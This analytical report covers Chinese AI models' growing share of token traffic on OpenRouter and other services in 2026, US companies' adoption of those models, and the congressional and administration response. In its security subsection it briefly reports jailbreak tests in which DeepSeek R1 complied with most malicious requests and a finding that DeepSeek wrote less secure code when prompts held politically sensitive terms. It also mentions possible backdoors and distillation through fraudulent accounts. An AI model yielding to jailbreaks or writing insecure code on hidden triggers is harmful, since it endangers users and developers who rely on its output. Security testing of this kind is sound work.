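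TechNode (2026) puts China's volume above 500 trillion tokens a day by June but names no official as the source. Daily volume had grown by 40% in the three months to March, and to reach that level it would have had to grow by more than 250% in the next three. Either growth accelerated sharply or the March and June figures measure different things.

Most of the 140 trillion tokens seem to come from ByteDance. Yang reports that its Doubao alone processed over 120 trillion tokens a day in April, and names AI-generated video as the main driver. Chatting can't explain that volume, because the Doubao chatbot had 100 million daily users in February, according to Gordon, and each would have needed about 1.2 million tokens a day. Video probably accounts for much of it, along with business customers and agents. Because a token of video is a different unit from a token of text, the volume is only very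 loosely comparable with OpenRouter's mostly text traffic.

Nobody publishes a worldwide total. In *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, Tunguz guessed 88 trillion tokens a day in 2025 and labelled the inputs "Estimates from thin air!" Google alone was processing more than that by May 2026. China's March volume, Google's products and OpenAI's API add up to 265 trillion tokens a day, which is a lower limit because it excludes ChatGPT, Anthropic, Meta and any growth in China after March. OpenRouter's 4.0 trillion is 1.5% of that sum.

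### What share did Chinese models have worldwide?

In spring 2026, headlines about "global usage" mostly repeated OpenRouter's figures. Other measures of Chinese models' share range from about 1% to more than half, largely because they count different things. They also differ in how much use inside China they include.

| What is counted | Figure | Use inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, May 2026 | Chinese models 38 to 51% | Very little |
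| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, May 2026 | DeepSeek alone 17% | Probably very little |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway, May 2026 | DeepSeek alone about 1% | Probably very little |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | Chinese models 41% | Partly |
| Time spent in AI apps, March 2026 | All apps except ChatGPT 20% | Probably incomplete |
| Scientific papers that use one model family, first half of 2026 | Chinese models about 27% | Yes |
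| All published token volumes | China at least 53% | Almost entirely |

In the last row, China's 140 trillion tokens are 53% of the 265 trillion above. With the June figure, the share would be 80%. Neither percentage is an estimate of the true share, because the sum leaves out most of what American companies process. But Chinese models may well have handled more than half of the world's tokens by spring 2026, mainly because of ByteDance's customers in China. OpenRouter's traffic is too small to matter to that question, since Chinese models processed 1.5 to 2 trillion tokens a day there in May, little more than 1% of China's own volume in March.

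Yang combines the OpenRouter data with China's national total of 140 trillion tokens and concludes that China overtook the United States in token usage. The OpenRouter data compare models by origin and mostly reflect use outside China, while no American equivalent exists for the national total. Yang is more careful about what the tokens are worth, and warns that companies will reward waste if they treat token consumption as a target.

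Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the site, but downloads don't measure how much a model is used. One download can serve a million users or none, and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. The 41% is also a share of open models only, because closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.5 can't be downloaded.

The Chinese presence is smallest in app use. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. It also said people spend four times as much time in ChatGPT as in the next largest app, and four times as much as in all other AI apps combined. Both time comparisons can be true only if the next largest app accounts for practically all the time spent outside ChatGPT, so at least one is probably wrong or covers a different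 set of apps. If the combined figure is right, all other AI apps together account for 20% of the time spent. The data may miss much of the use in China, where Doubao is the most popular AI app.

Unlike the developers who use OpenRouter, consumers usually pick a familiar product and often pay nothing, so it isn't surprising that they hardly used Chinese models while the developers used them heavily.

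### The same month on Vercel's gateway

The closest comparison to OpenRouter is AI Gateway, a service from Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. It also gives developers access to many companies' models, and it handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, compared with OpenRouter's 124 trillion.

DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, which put it in third place, ahead of OpenAI. Vercel attributes almost all of this to V4 Flash and V4 Pro. DeepSeek's share of spending rose from under 0.2% to about 1%. Anthropic's share of tokens rose from 26% to 32% and its share of spending from 61% to 65%. OpenAI had about 13% of both tokens and spending.

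Total tokens on OpenRouter grew by 20% in May and total spending grew by 43%, so the average price per token rose by almost 20% despite DeepSeek's low prices.

| | Tokens, April | Tokens, May | Spending, April | Spending, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 38 | 61 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | under 1 | 20 | under 0.2 | about 1.4 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| All others | about 60 | 46 | about 27 | 30 |
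| Total | 100 | 120 | 100 | 143 |

Anthropic received about three quarters of the additional spending, and DeepSeek about 3%. Anthropic's traffic grew by nearly half, so DeepSeek's tokens can't have come from a net loss of traffic at Anthropic. The other companies' traffic fell by about a quarter.

In April, xAI and MiniMax handled much of the traffic from coding agents, but both dropped sharply in May. That month, DeepSeek had 49% of coding tokens and 4% of the cost, while Anthropic had 28% of the tokens and 70% of the cost. DeepSeek seems to have mainly replaced other cheap models. Since MiniMax is also Chinese, the total Chinese share on the gateway probably rose by less than DeepSeek's.

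An Anthropic token cost about 35 times as much as a DeepSeek token across the whole gateway, and about 31 times as much in coding. Vercel calculates spending from list prices because some customers pay the model companies directly. The figures don't include discounts that large customers negotiate, so Anthropic's real share of spending may be somewhat lower.

Vercel interprets the data as a sign that developers were dividing up their work, using cheap models for high-volume tasks and expensive ones where quality mattered. Consistent with this, Anthropic had 70 to 80% of spending in each of the three uses Vercel considers high-stakes (generating apps, back-office work and coding), and most apps with more than a million requests used at least 11 models. But Vercel sells a service for dividing work among models, and its count of models doesn't show how evenly the apps used them.

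Vercel also infers that DeepSeek's V4 models were good enough for production work, since earlier cheap models hadn't gained such a share. That is reasonable, though DeepSeek's price cut for cached input in late April made V4 Flash unusually cheap for agents. Price also mattered to Google's customers that month. At the end of May, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 7% of the Flash models' tokens, while the older, cheaper Gemini 3 Flash had 90%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had been out for less than two weeks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken 30% of its family's traffic right after its release in February.

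### What half of the tokens is worth

OpenRouter doesn't publish spending by country, so the Chinese share of the money requires an estimate. If Chinese models have a share $s$ of tokens, and other models' tokens cost $r$ times as much on average, the Chinese share of spending is

$$\frac{s}{s + r\,(1-s)}.$$

Three datasets give a value for $r$. Codesota estimates that Chinese companies had 52% of tokens and 22% of spending in March and April, which implies 3.8. Open-weight models had 48.4% of tokens and 15.3% of spending in mid-April, which implies 5.2. On Vercel's gateway, the average token from other companies cost about 20 times as much as one from DeepSeek.

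| Price ratio $r$ | 38% of tokens | 51% of tokens | 60% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 14% of spending | 21% | 28% |
| 5.2 | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% | 7% |

The first two rows probably come closest for May. The last row would apply only if all Chinese models were as cheap as DeepSeek's, but Kimi K2.6 cost far more. V4 Flash's growth made the average Chinese token cheaper between April and late May, so the true share may be towards the lower end of the 11 to 21% range. With a price ratio between 3.8 and 5.2, Chinese models would need about 80% of the tokens to receive half the money.

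Sacra's estimate of OpenRouter's revenue can be used to convert these shares into dollars. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026, after four months of growth at 29% a month. That growth rate implies about $84 million a year in May, or $7 million a month. OpenRouter keeps 5 to 5.5% of what customers pay in, so they paid roughly $127 to 140 million in May. Chinese models' share of that spending would be $14 to 29 million.

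These amounts could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They imply an average price of over $1 per million tokens, while the agent session described earlier costs $1.53 per million with GPT-5.5 and about 2 cents with V4 Flash. An average above $1 is possible only if customers used caching much less than in that example or bought a lot of credit they hadn't yet spent.

Sacra's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that token volume nearly tripled after March and that revenue per token fell by about 60%. Those changes would have raised annual revenue by about a fifth, from about $50 million to $60 million, but Sacra reports a rise to $140 million. If the volume and revenue figures are right, revenue per token can hardly have changed. The 60% fall may cover a longer period, in which case the May estimate could still be right.

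Estimates of spending depend heavily on how they are calculated. Vantage's independent estimates in *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) put spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter at $1.82 million on 27 July and $251,000 on 28 July, although their token count rose by 18%. The calculation must have changed, because customers didn't cut their spending by 86% overnight. Shares of tokens and spending also differ among a single company's models. Vantage estimates that on 27 November GPT-6 Luna had 49% of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter and 2% of the spending, while the much more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra had 7% of the tokens and about 70% of the spending.

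Even the high estimate is small next to OpenAI's revenue. Sacra's *OpenAI* (2026) gives $6.7 billion for the second quarter, or $2.2 billion a month, including ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenRouter's customers spent about 6% of that monthly amount in May on all companies' models combined.

Spending on Chinese models through OpenRouter in May was at least comparable to the average monthly revenue of two Chinese startups, MiniMax and Zhipu, in 2025. According to Gordon, MiniMax had revenue of $79 million that year and Zhipu about $105 million, or about $15 million a month combined. But much of the OpenRouter spending went to the companies hosting the models rather than their developers.

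### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers name the models they used and their choices don't depend on any one gateway. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to remove false matches (such as "solar" energy for the model SOLAR), papers that only mentioned a model, and statements about using AI to write the text. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 in which a model was a research tool or the object of study.

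Papers that use a single family of models are the most informative, since a paper comparing many models will include the well-known ones anyway. OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% of these single-family papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen reached 22.0%. Chinese models, including Qwen, together accounted for about 27%. In papers that compared several families, Qwen appeared almost as often as GPT (62.1% for Qwen and 64.6% for GPT).

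Dunivin estimated how likely a paper was to use a Chinese open-weight model, adjusting for its date and field. The likelihood varied greatly with the authors' affiliations.

| First or last author | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At an institution in China | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Outside China, with a Chinese name | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| No visible link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% |

The last row gives the best available figure for how far Chinese models had spread among people with no obvious reason to prefer them. That figure had grown about 30-fold in three years but was still far below the Chinese share on OpenRouter. The authors in that row used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones, in 18.5% of papers. Authors in China used other open-weight models slightly less than everyone else did, so a preference for openness can't explain why they used Chinese models so much.

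The 9.2% figure may be too low. Dunivin could determine a country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, compared with 77.1% of all papers that used a single model family, so the analysis leaves out most of the Qwen papers. Publication also takes months, so many of these papers must describe work from 2025, before the models that led OpenRouter in May existed.

Scientists also have different needs: they often have to retrain a model or keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the work. Qwen comes in many sizes that fit on a university's own machines. Popularity among developers who rent models by the token evidently doesn't carry over to laboratories, at least not quickly. DeepSeek, the largest model maker on OpenRouter from mid-May, appeared in only 3.0% of the single-family papers, and Kimi appeared in 0.1%.

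### Early sign or unusual corner?

Tunguz writes that OpenRouter is "not the whole AI economy" but is close to the frontier of API use. He found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens among the models he could classify, but he describes them as a fraction of overall AI use.

DeepSeek provides the strongest evidence that OpenRouter traffic is an early sign of wider use. Its share on Vercel's gateway reached 17% in May, and its share on OpenRouter rose from about 10% at the start of the month to 18.7% in the first week of June. Vercel's customers otherwise had quite different habits, sending nearly three times as large a share of their traffic to Anthropic in the spring as OpenRouter's users did. Both groups adopted the same cheap model within weeks, so its success on OpenRouter wasn't just due to a few hobbyists or one bulk buyer.

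Large companies moved in the same direction, though more slowly. By April, 5,000 of Microsoft's Foundry customers had used open-source models. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that revenue from those models grew tenfold in the year to autumn 2026, while total Foundry revenue somewhat more than tripled, so the open models' share of revenue roughly tripled. Microsoft doesn't give the starting level, and the category includes European and American models, so this is only weak evidence of a shift to Chinese ones.

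OpenRouter is small enough that its rankings can change completely without much effect on the wider market. Google's own developers were using more than 3 trillion tokens a day in internal coding tools in May, about three quarters of OpenRouter's entire traffic. Pichai also mentioned companies that each process about 1 trillion tokens a day. If one of them had moved its traffic to OpenRouter, its chosen model would have ranked first by a wide margin.

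American companies' direct business kept growing while Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter. Pichai (2026) reported in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's API traffic was 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. The increase is 8.6 trillion tokens a day, more than twice OpenRouter's daily volume in May.

OpenRouter is probably a good early indicator for routine, high-volume work where buyers choose a model mainly by price and can easily check the results. A change of leader on OpenRouter has little predictive value for consumer apps and long company contracts, where people rarely compare prices per token.

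## June and July 2026: use by US companies and the reaction

By July 2026, Chinese models were probably handling about half of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Companies that explained the change mostly cited cost. Because the models were Chinese, Congress raised questions and the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions.

### The share of US companies' tokens

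On 7 July, CNBC reported that US companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, peaking at 46%. The average was 11% over the twelve months before that date and 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Those two periods overlap by about five months, so the averages imply a share of roughly 16% from July 2025 to early February 2026. The share then roughly doubled within weeks, as OpenClaw was spreading and coding agents were offering MiniMax M2.5 for free.

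The reports don't explain how OpenRouter decides that a customer is a US company. It most likely uses billing addresses, as Aubakirova and colleagues did for their regional figures. If so, a "US company" could be anything from DoorDash to a programmer with a business account, while an American company that pays through an Irish subsidiary wouldn't count. A 46% share of tokens also doesn't mean that 46% of US companies use Chinese models, because a few heavy users of agents can account for most of the tokens.

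Higher figures followed within weeks. Wallstreetcn reported a record share of about 58%, but also a brief rise to 63% in the first week of July. Both figures can be right only if the 58% is an average over several weeks. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) dates the 63% to mid-July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes the 63% to the financial site GuruFocus and cites Bloomberg for roughly 60%.

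These figures are hard to reconcile with CNBC's peak of 46%. If CNBC's data ran to the end of June, the share would have had to rise 17 points in about a week. On OpenRouter as a whole, the charted Chinese models' share rose only from 44% to 48% in that time.

A different denominator could explain the gap. In CNBC's figures for the whole service, 20% of tokens in late June had no country assigned. If the same share of US companies' tokens was unclassified and the later reports excluded them, CNBC's peak of 46% of all tokens would become 57.5% of classified tokens. The 63% would then be about 50% of all tokens, four points above CNBC's peak, which matches the rise on the whole service. This is a guess, because none of the reports gives its denominator.

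Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens differs from their platform-wide share because it excludes customers elsewhere, who accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's use in 2025. In spring 2025, Chinese models had about 15% of all tokens but less than 5% of US companies' tokens. If US customers sent 47% of all tokens, the same as their reported share of users, Chinese models would have had about 24% of other customers' tokens. By late June 2026, the platform-wide share was 48%. The same calculation, using CNBC's figure of 46% for US companies, gives about 50% for other customers, so US companies had nearly caught up with them.

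The share for US companies and the platform-wide share are easy to confuse because they were close that summer. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) gives the 46% for US companies and 46.4% for the whole platform. Its 13.9% for Alibaba's Qwen is the same as the figure in Digital Applied's April table, so the platform-wide numbers may come from different months.

### The rankings in June and July

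The charted Chinese models processed 18.8 trillion tokens in the week of 15 to 21 June. Three weeks later they processed 27.6 trillion, according to *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上* (宋, 2026).

| Trillion tokens | 15–21 June | 6–12 July |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy3 (free) | not yet released | 6.13 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 3.94 | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.94 | 5.22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3.77 | 4.26 |
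| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | not reported | 3.19 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | not on the chart | 2.04 |
| All charted Chinese models | 18.81 | 27.58 |
| All charted US models | 5.76 | 6.33 |
| All traffic | 46.7 | 54.6 |

Tencent released the finished Hy3 on 6 July and offered it free at first, as it had with the preview. Hy3 immediately took first place from V4 Flash, which had held it for seven weeks. The charted Chinese models now had 50.5% of all traffic, a majority even if none of the tokens in "Others" were Chinese. Excluding Hy3's free traffic from both the Chinese and overall totals lowers their share to 44%, so the charted majority depended on the free offer.

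OpenRouter's total token volume rose by 12.6% in the week of Hy3's launch. Cheng writes that the free versions of Hy3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra raised total volume by roughly 150% in a week, but that figure is probably for traffic to free models. Chinese models had held the top six places in early April, so Minevich is wrong that they took all of the top five for the first time in July.

### What individual companies said

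Few companies talk publicly about using Chinese models, and those that do rarely say whether they go through OpenRouter. Their accounts can't confirm OpenRouter's traffic shares, but they show what kind of work companies moved to Chinese models.

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with over two dozen employees, made the most complete switch to a Chinese model. Its AI assistants, which manage email and calendars, at first relied heavily on Anthropic's models. Chief executive Flo Crivello said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic had become Lindy's largest expense, "more than payroll". In June, Crivello announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4, which he said was ten times cheaper and had saved millions of dollars. The saving is plausible, since the agent session priced earlier would cost about 15 times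 as much with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's own prices. Crivello wrote on X that Lindy used the model through an American company, according to Rest of World's *US Companies Increasingly Turn To Cheaper Chinese AI* (2026).

Airbnb was more guarded about its use of Chinese models. In October 2025, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", and later clarified that Airbnb sent no data to the models' developers. By July 2026, Airbnb was telling CNBC that its AI work ran mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese open-weight models was "limited" and "routed exclusively through U.S.-based, certified providers". Cheng sees this as a company using Chinese technology while avoiding being seen to use it. By July, two House committees had asked Airbnb in writing how it accessed such models.

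DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said the company gave lower-level tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and kept Anthropic's most capable public model, Fable, for the hardest ones, according to the Greek news site LiFO, which cites the Financial Times. Fortune (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was also switching to Chinese models to cut costs. The coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its own agent, Composer 2, so some programmers may be using a model derived from a Chinese one without having chosen to.

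European companies had another reason to look beyond American models. In June, the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on national security grounds, which showed companies abroad that they could suddenly lose access to an American model. Siemens said it wanted "flexibility" and used tools from DeepSeek and Zhipu alongside American and French models.

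Other companies stayed with American models. Jon Gordner, who runs a weeks-old startup called Comment.io, told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if the company then spent two or three weeks fixing the model's mistakes. Comment.io also got tokens at a large discount through monthly subscriptions from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gordner expected to reconsider Chinese models once those discounts ended. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cautioned against calling the trend a migration. He described companies that try an open model for one task and keep Claude for another (Sataua, 2026, *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models*).

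### What a US host changes

When an American company downloads V4 Flash and runs it for customers on its own servers, DeepSeek receives none of the customers' text, so it can't train on that text or give it to the Chinese government.

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China raised that risk in their April letter to Airbnb (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They cited China's National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and its Cybersecurity Law, which requires them to give the police technical support. Their warning about data exposure covers models accessed through a remote API. The exposure is most serious when a company under Chinese jurisdiction runs the servers or handles the text along the way.

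The American host still receives the text, and its contract determines whether it may store the text or train on it. A company can keep its text from the host only by running the model on its own machines. Atalan estimates that the hardware costs about $30,000. That may be enough for a small model, but not for the eight large GPUs that Tencent recommends for Hy3 preview.

Choosing an open-weight model on OpenRouter doesn't by itself keep a customer's text in the United States. DeepSeek is one of V4 Flash's hosts, so a customer has to exclude it or specify which hosts are acceptable. Hy3 preview's only host in May was based in Singapore, so its customers had no American option.

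| Concern | Maker's own service | US host | Company's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reaches a company under Chinese law | Yes | No, if no Chinese company handles the requests | No |
| Another company could store the text or train on it | Depends on the maker's terms | Depends on the host's terms | No |
| Censored or slanted answers | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Harmful or insecure output | Possible | Possible | Possible |
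| Doubts about how the maker trained the model | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last three rows are the same everywhere because a model's behaviour comes from its parameters. China's rules for generative AI require output to reflect "socialist core values", and the committees argue that American products built on Chinese models may pass on Chinese censorship without their developers noticing. Censorship matters more for a chatbot that answers questions about history than for a program that sorts invoices. A company that has the parameters can retrain the model or filter its answers, at extra cost.

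On security, the committees cite tests of DeepSeek R1. When CAISI used common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Cisco reported that every attack it tried on R1 succeeded. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) notes that CAISI's results apply only to the DeepSeek versions it tested. R1 dates from January 2025, well before the models US companies were adopting in 2026. The committees assume that Qwen has the same weaknesses because the same Chinese rules apply to it, but they cite no test of Qwen.

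The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's model was significantly more likely to write insecure code when the prompt contained terms that are politically sensitive in China. For coding agents, this finding is more worrying, and a developer would have little reason to suspect such a link.

The committees also asked Airbnb whether anyone had checked the parameters for hidden backdoors, though they cited no case of one being found. The software that loads a model can also be dangerous. TechRepublic describes a flaw in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library that could let a malicious configuration file run code on the machine loading the model. An American company that hosts a model is also exposed to this flaw, and its customers depend on its checks.

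Some warnings don't distinguish between these ways of using a model. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Sataua that startups using Chinese models risk exposing their code and user data to foreign surveillance. The warning fits DeepSeek's own service, but not V4 Flash on an American host that sends no data abroad.

### The accusations of copying

American officials also accused Chinese companies of building their models by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model on a large scale without permission. Model makers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

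Anthropic made the most specific accusation, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Tom's Hardware reports. Google had documented similar attempts against Gemini, according to Just Security.

The dispute escalated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, said Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distil American models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable in this way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but didn't explain the term in the reported remarks. If the watermarks are characteristic phrases, a Chinese model could have picked them up through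 distillation or from the many web pages that American models have written. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained on GPT outputs.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July. The ministry argued that Chinese models had appeared very soon after American ones and that some were already world-leading. The timing is weak evidence, because a company can start collecting a model's answers on the day of its release, or use an older model's answers. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it did not name any.

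### Washington's response

Congress began questioning individual companies in April, with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor. It asked Airbnb to list every Chinese model it used or tested, where the data went, and any security tests it had done. In late July, the chairmen sent a similar letter to DoorDash. They acknowledged that companies choose these models because they are cheap and perform well, and called for better American open-weight alternatives.

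The two committees' websites quote one sentence of the DoorDash letter differently. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models, while the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) has "reduce" instead of "scrutinize."

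The administration threatened more restrictions than it imposed. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that in June it was still holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to listed companies. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to trade tensions and President Trump's planned visit to China. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open-source models, and Kimi K3 revived those efforts.

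Bessent made the sanctions threat on Fox Business on 21 July. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft", and that it could sanction foreign companies for such theft. He also said that companies using Chinese models might have to tell their customers. In a post on X that week, he wrote that both sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table".

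An Entity List designation might affect American users less than Axios suggests. Axios writes that it would effectively cut off US access without a licence, but the list restricts exports to the named company, and an American host that has already downloaded V4 Flash under its MIT licence doesn't need to send DeepSeek anything. Treasury sanctions could reach further, because they can prohibit Americans from dealing with a company at all.

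No general ban on Chinese open-weight models was in force by 28 July, according to TechRepublic. In early August, the White House presented an AI framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review. The framework left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular models.

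American companies would have resisted any ban. China's commerce ministry pointed out that nearly 200 US startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, although OpenAI competes with them. Many of the other signatories had a commercial interest, since companies such as Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Beijing was also considering limits on foreign use of China's best models.

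### Did cheap models threaten OpenAI and Anthropic?

Bosa had argued in May that cheap Chinese models put the planned IPOs of OpenAI and Anthropic at risk. According to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*, both companies were hoping by June for valuations close to a trillion dollars, while Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had limited how much their staff used AI or pushed them towards cheaper models. If customers could get most of their work done for a tenth of the price, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue might never grow enough to justify those valuations.

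Token shares are a poor measure of this threat. Anthropic had 12% of OpenRouter's tokens in the spring but, by Codesota's estimate, nearly half of the spending. It could therefore lose a lot of routine traffic without losing much revenue if it kept the difficult work.

Data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, suggest that price mattered among Anthropic's own customers too. Nolan (2026) reports that Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian concluded that Fable had reached the limit of what businesses would pay. The figures show that customers were choosing cheaper Anthropic models, but they don't measure how many had switched to Chinese models.

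Kharazian told NPR in July that American companies would probably respond to Chinese competition, and they soon did. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Chinese competition thus put pressure on American companies' prices even when their customers stayed. Gordner had expected the two companies to have to charge more as they prepared to go public.

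## August to December 2026: whether the lead lasted

Chinese models kept and widened their lead through the end of November. 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍*, counted 252 trillion tokens on OpenRouter for 23 to 29 November, the latest week with published totals. The charted Chinese models processed 165.9 trillion of them, or 66% of all traffic, not counting any Chinese models in "Others". The claim that Chinese models had "more than 60%" of traffic was almost certainly too high in May but was true by late November.

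### The weekly totals

| Week (2026) | All traffic | Charted Chinese models | Charted US models | Minimum Chinese share of all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 August | 69 | 34.3 | 9.2 | 50% |
| 17–23 August | 93* | 40.5* | 9.7* | 43% |
| 24–30 August | 113 | 55.2 | 17.1 | 49% |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 48% |
| 28 September–4 October | 166* | 57.5* | 16.2* | 35% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 50% |
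| 19–25 October | 188 | 93.5 | 22.5 | 50% |
| 2–8 November | 210 | 116.2 | 14.0 | 55% |
| 9–15 November | 211 | 119.1 | 14.8 | 56% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 53% |
| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.9 | 13.9 | 66% |

Traffic is in trillions of tokens, and an asterisk marks a number calculated from a growth rate. The last column counts all of "Others" as non-Chinese, so the true Chinese share was higher.

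DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌* gives a better minimum for the Chinese share in the week of 3 to 9 August, because it covers the 20 most-used models, not just the nine on the chart. The Chinese models among them had 39.2 trillion tokens, or 57% of all traffic, which is a clear majority. About 5 trillion of those tokens came from models below ninth place, which the chart counts as "Others". At least 19% of "Others" was therefore Chinese that week, about twice the 9% that CNBC's figures implied for late June.

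The low share in the week of 28 September probably comes from an anonymous model that the National Business Daily couldn't assign to a country. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) implies that DeepSeek was not in first place that week, even though its V4.1 Flash had about 26 trillion tokens, more than all charted American models together. Traffic outside the two country totals fell by 26 trillion tokens the following week. An unassigned model would explain both DeepSeek's ranking and this fall.

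Most of the rise in November came from one model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, which processed 100 trillion tokens in the last week. The other charted Chinese models had 43% of the remaining traffic.

### What the run of consecutive weeks counts

By the National Business Daily's count, charted Chinese models had processed more tokens than charted American ones for 31 consecutive weeks by 29 November, in a run that began on 27 April.

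This count treats narrow and wide leads alike. Chinese models handled about twice as many tokens as American models in early May and 12 times as many in late November. The chart's ratios also exaggerate the lead, as they did in spring. In the week of 3 to 9 August, the ratio was 3.7 to 1 on the chart but 2.4 to 1 among the 20 most-used models.

The count also does not show which model was used most. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, an American model, led in the twentieth week, 7 to 13 September, with 18.2 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

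The starting date of the lead also depends on the chart, since Chinese models may never have lost the overall lead in April. They clearly led from 26 October onward, because the charted Chinese models alone had more than half of all tokens every week.

### The dip in mid-November

In the week of 16 to 22 November, charted Chinese traffic fell by 7.9 trillion tokens and charted American traffic rose by 4.4 trillion, while total traffic hardly changed. 刘 (2026) reported in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that total traffic grew by 8.25%, but that was the growth rate for the first week of November.

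Tencent accounts for the Chinese decline. Its Hy4 had been in second place with 18.1 trillion tokens, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中國產品包攬全球AI大模型周調用量榜前四席，騰訊混元Hy4衝進前二*. A week later it was off the chart, so it had lost at least 78% of its traffic. Hy4 flash, a smaller model Tencent released on 16 November, entered the chart with 10.2 trillion. That was 7.9 trillion less than Hy4's earlier total, the same as the fall in the Chinese total, so the other Chinese models' gains and losses cancelled out.

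The American rise came mostly from one free model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had just entered the chart in ninth place. *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026) gives growth rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models which imply that Nemotron accounted for about 3.9 trillion tokens, or nine-tenths of the American increase.

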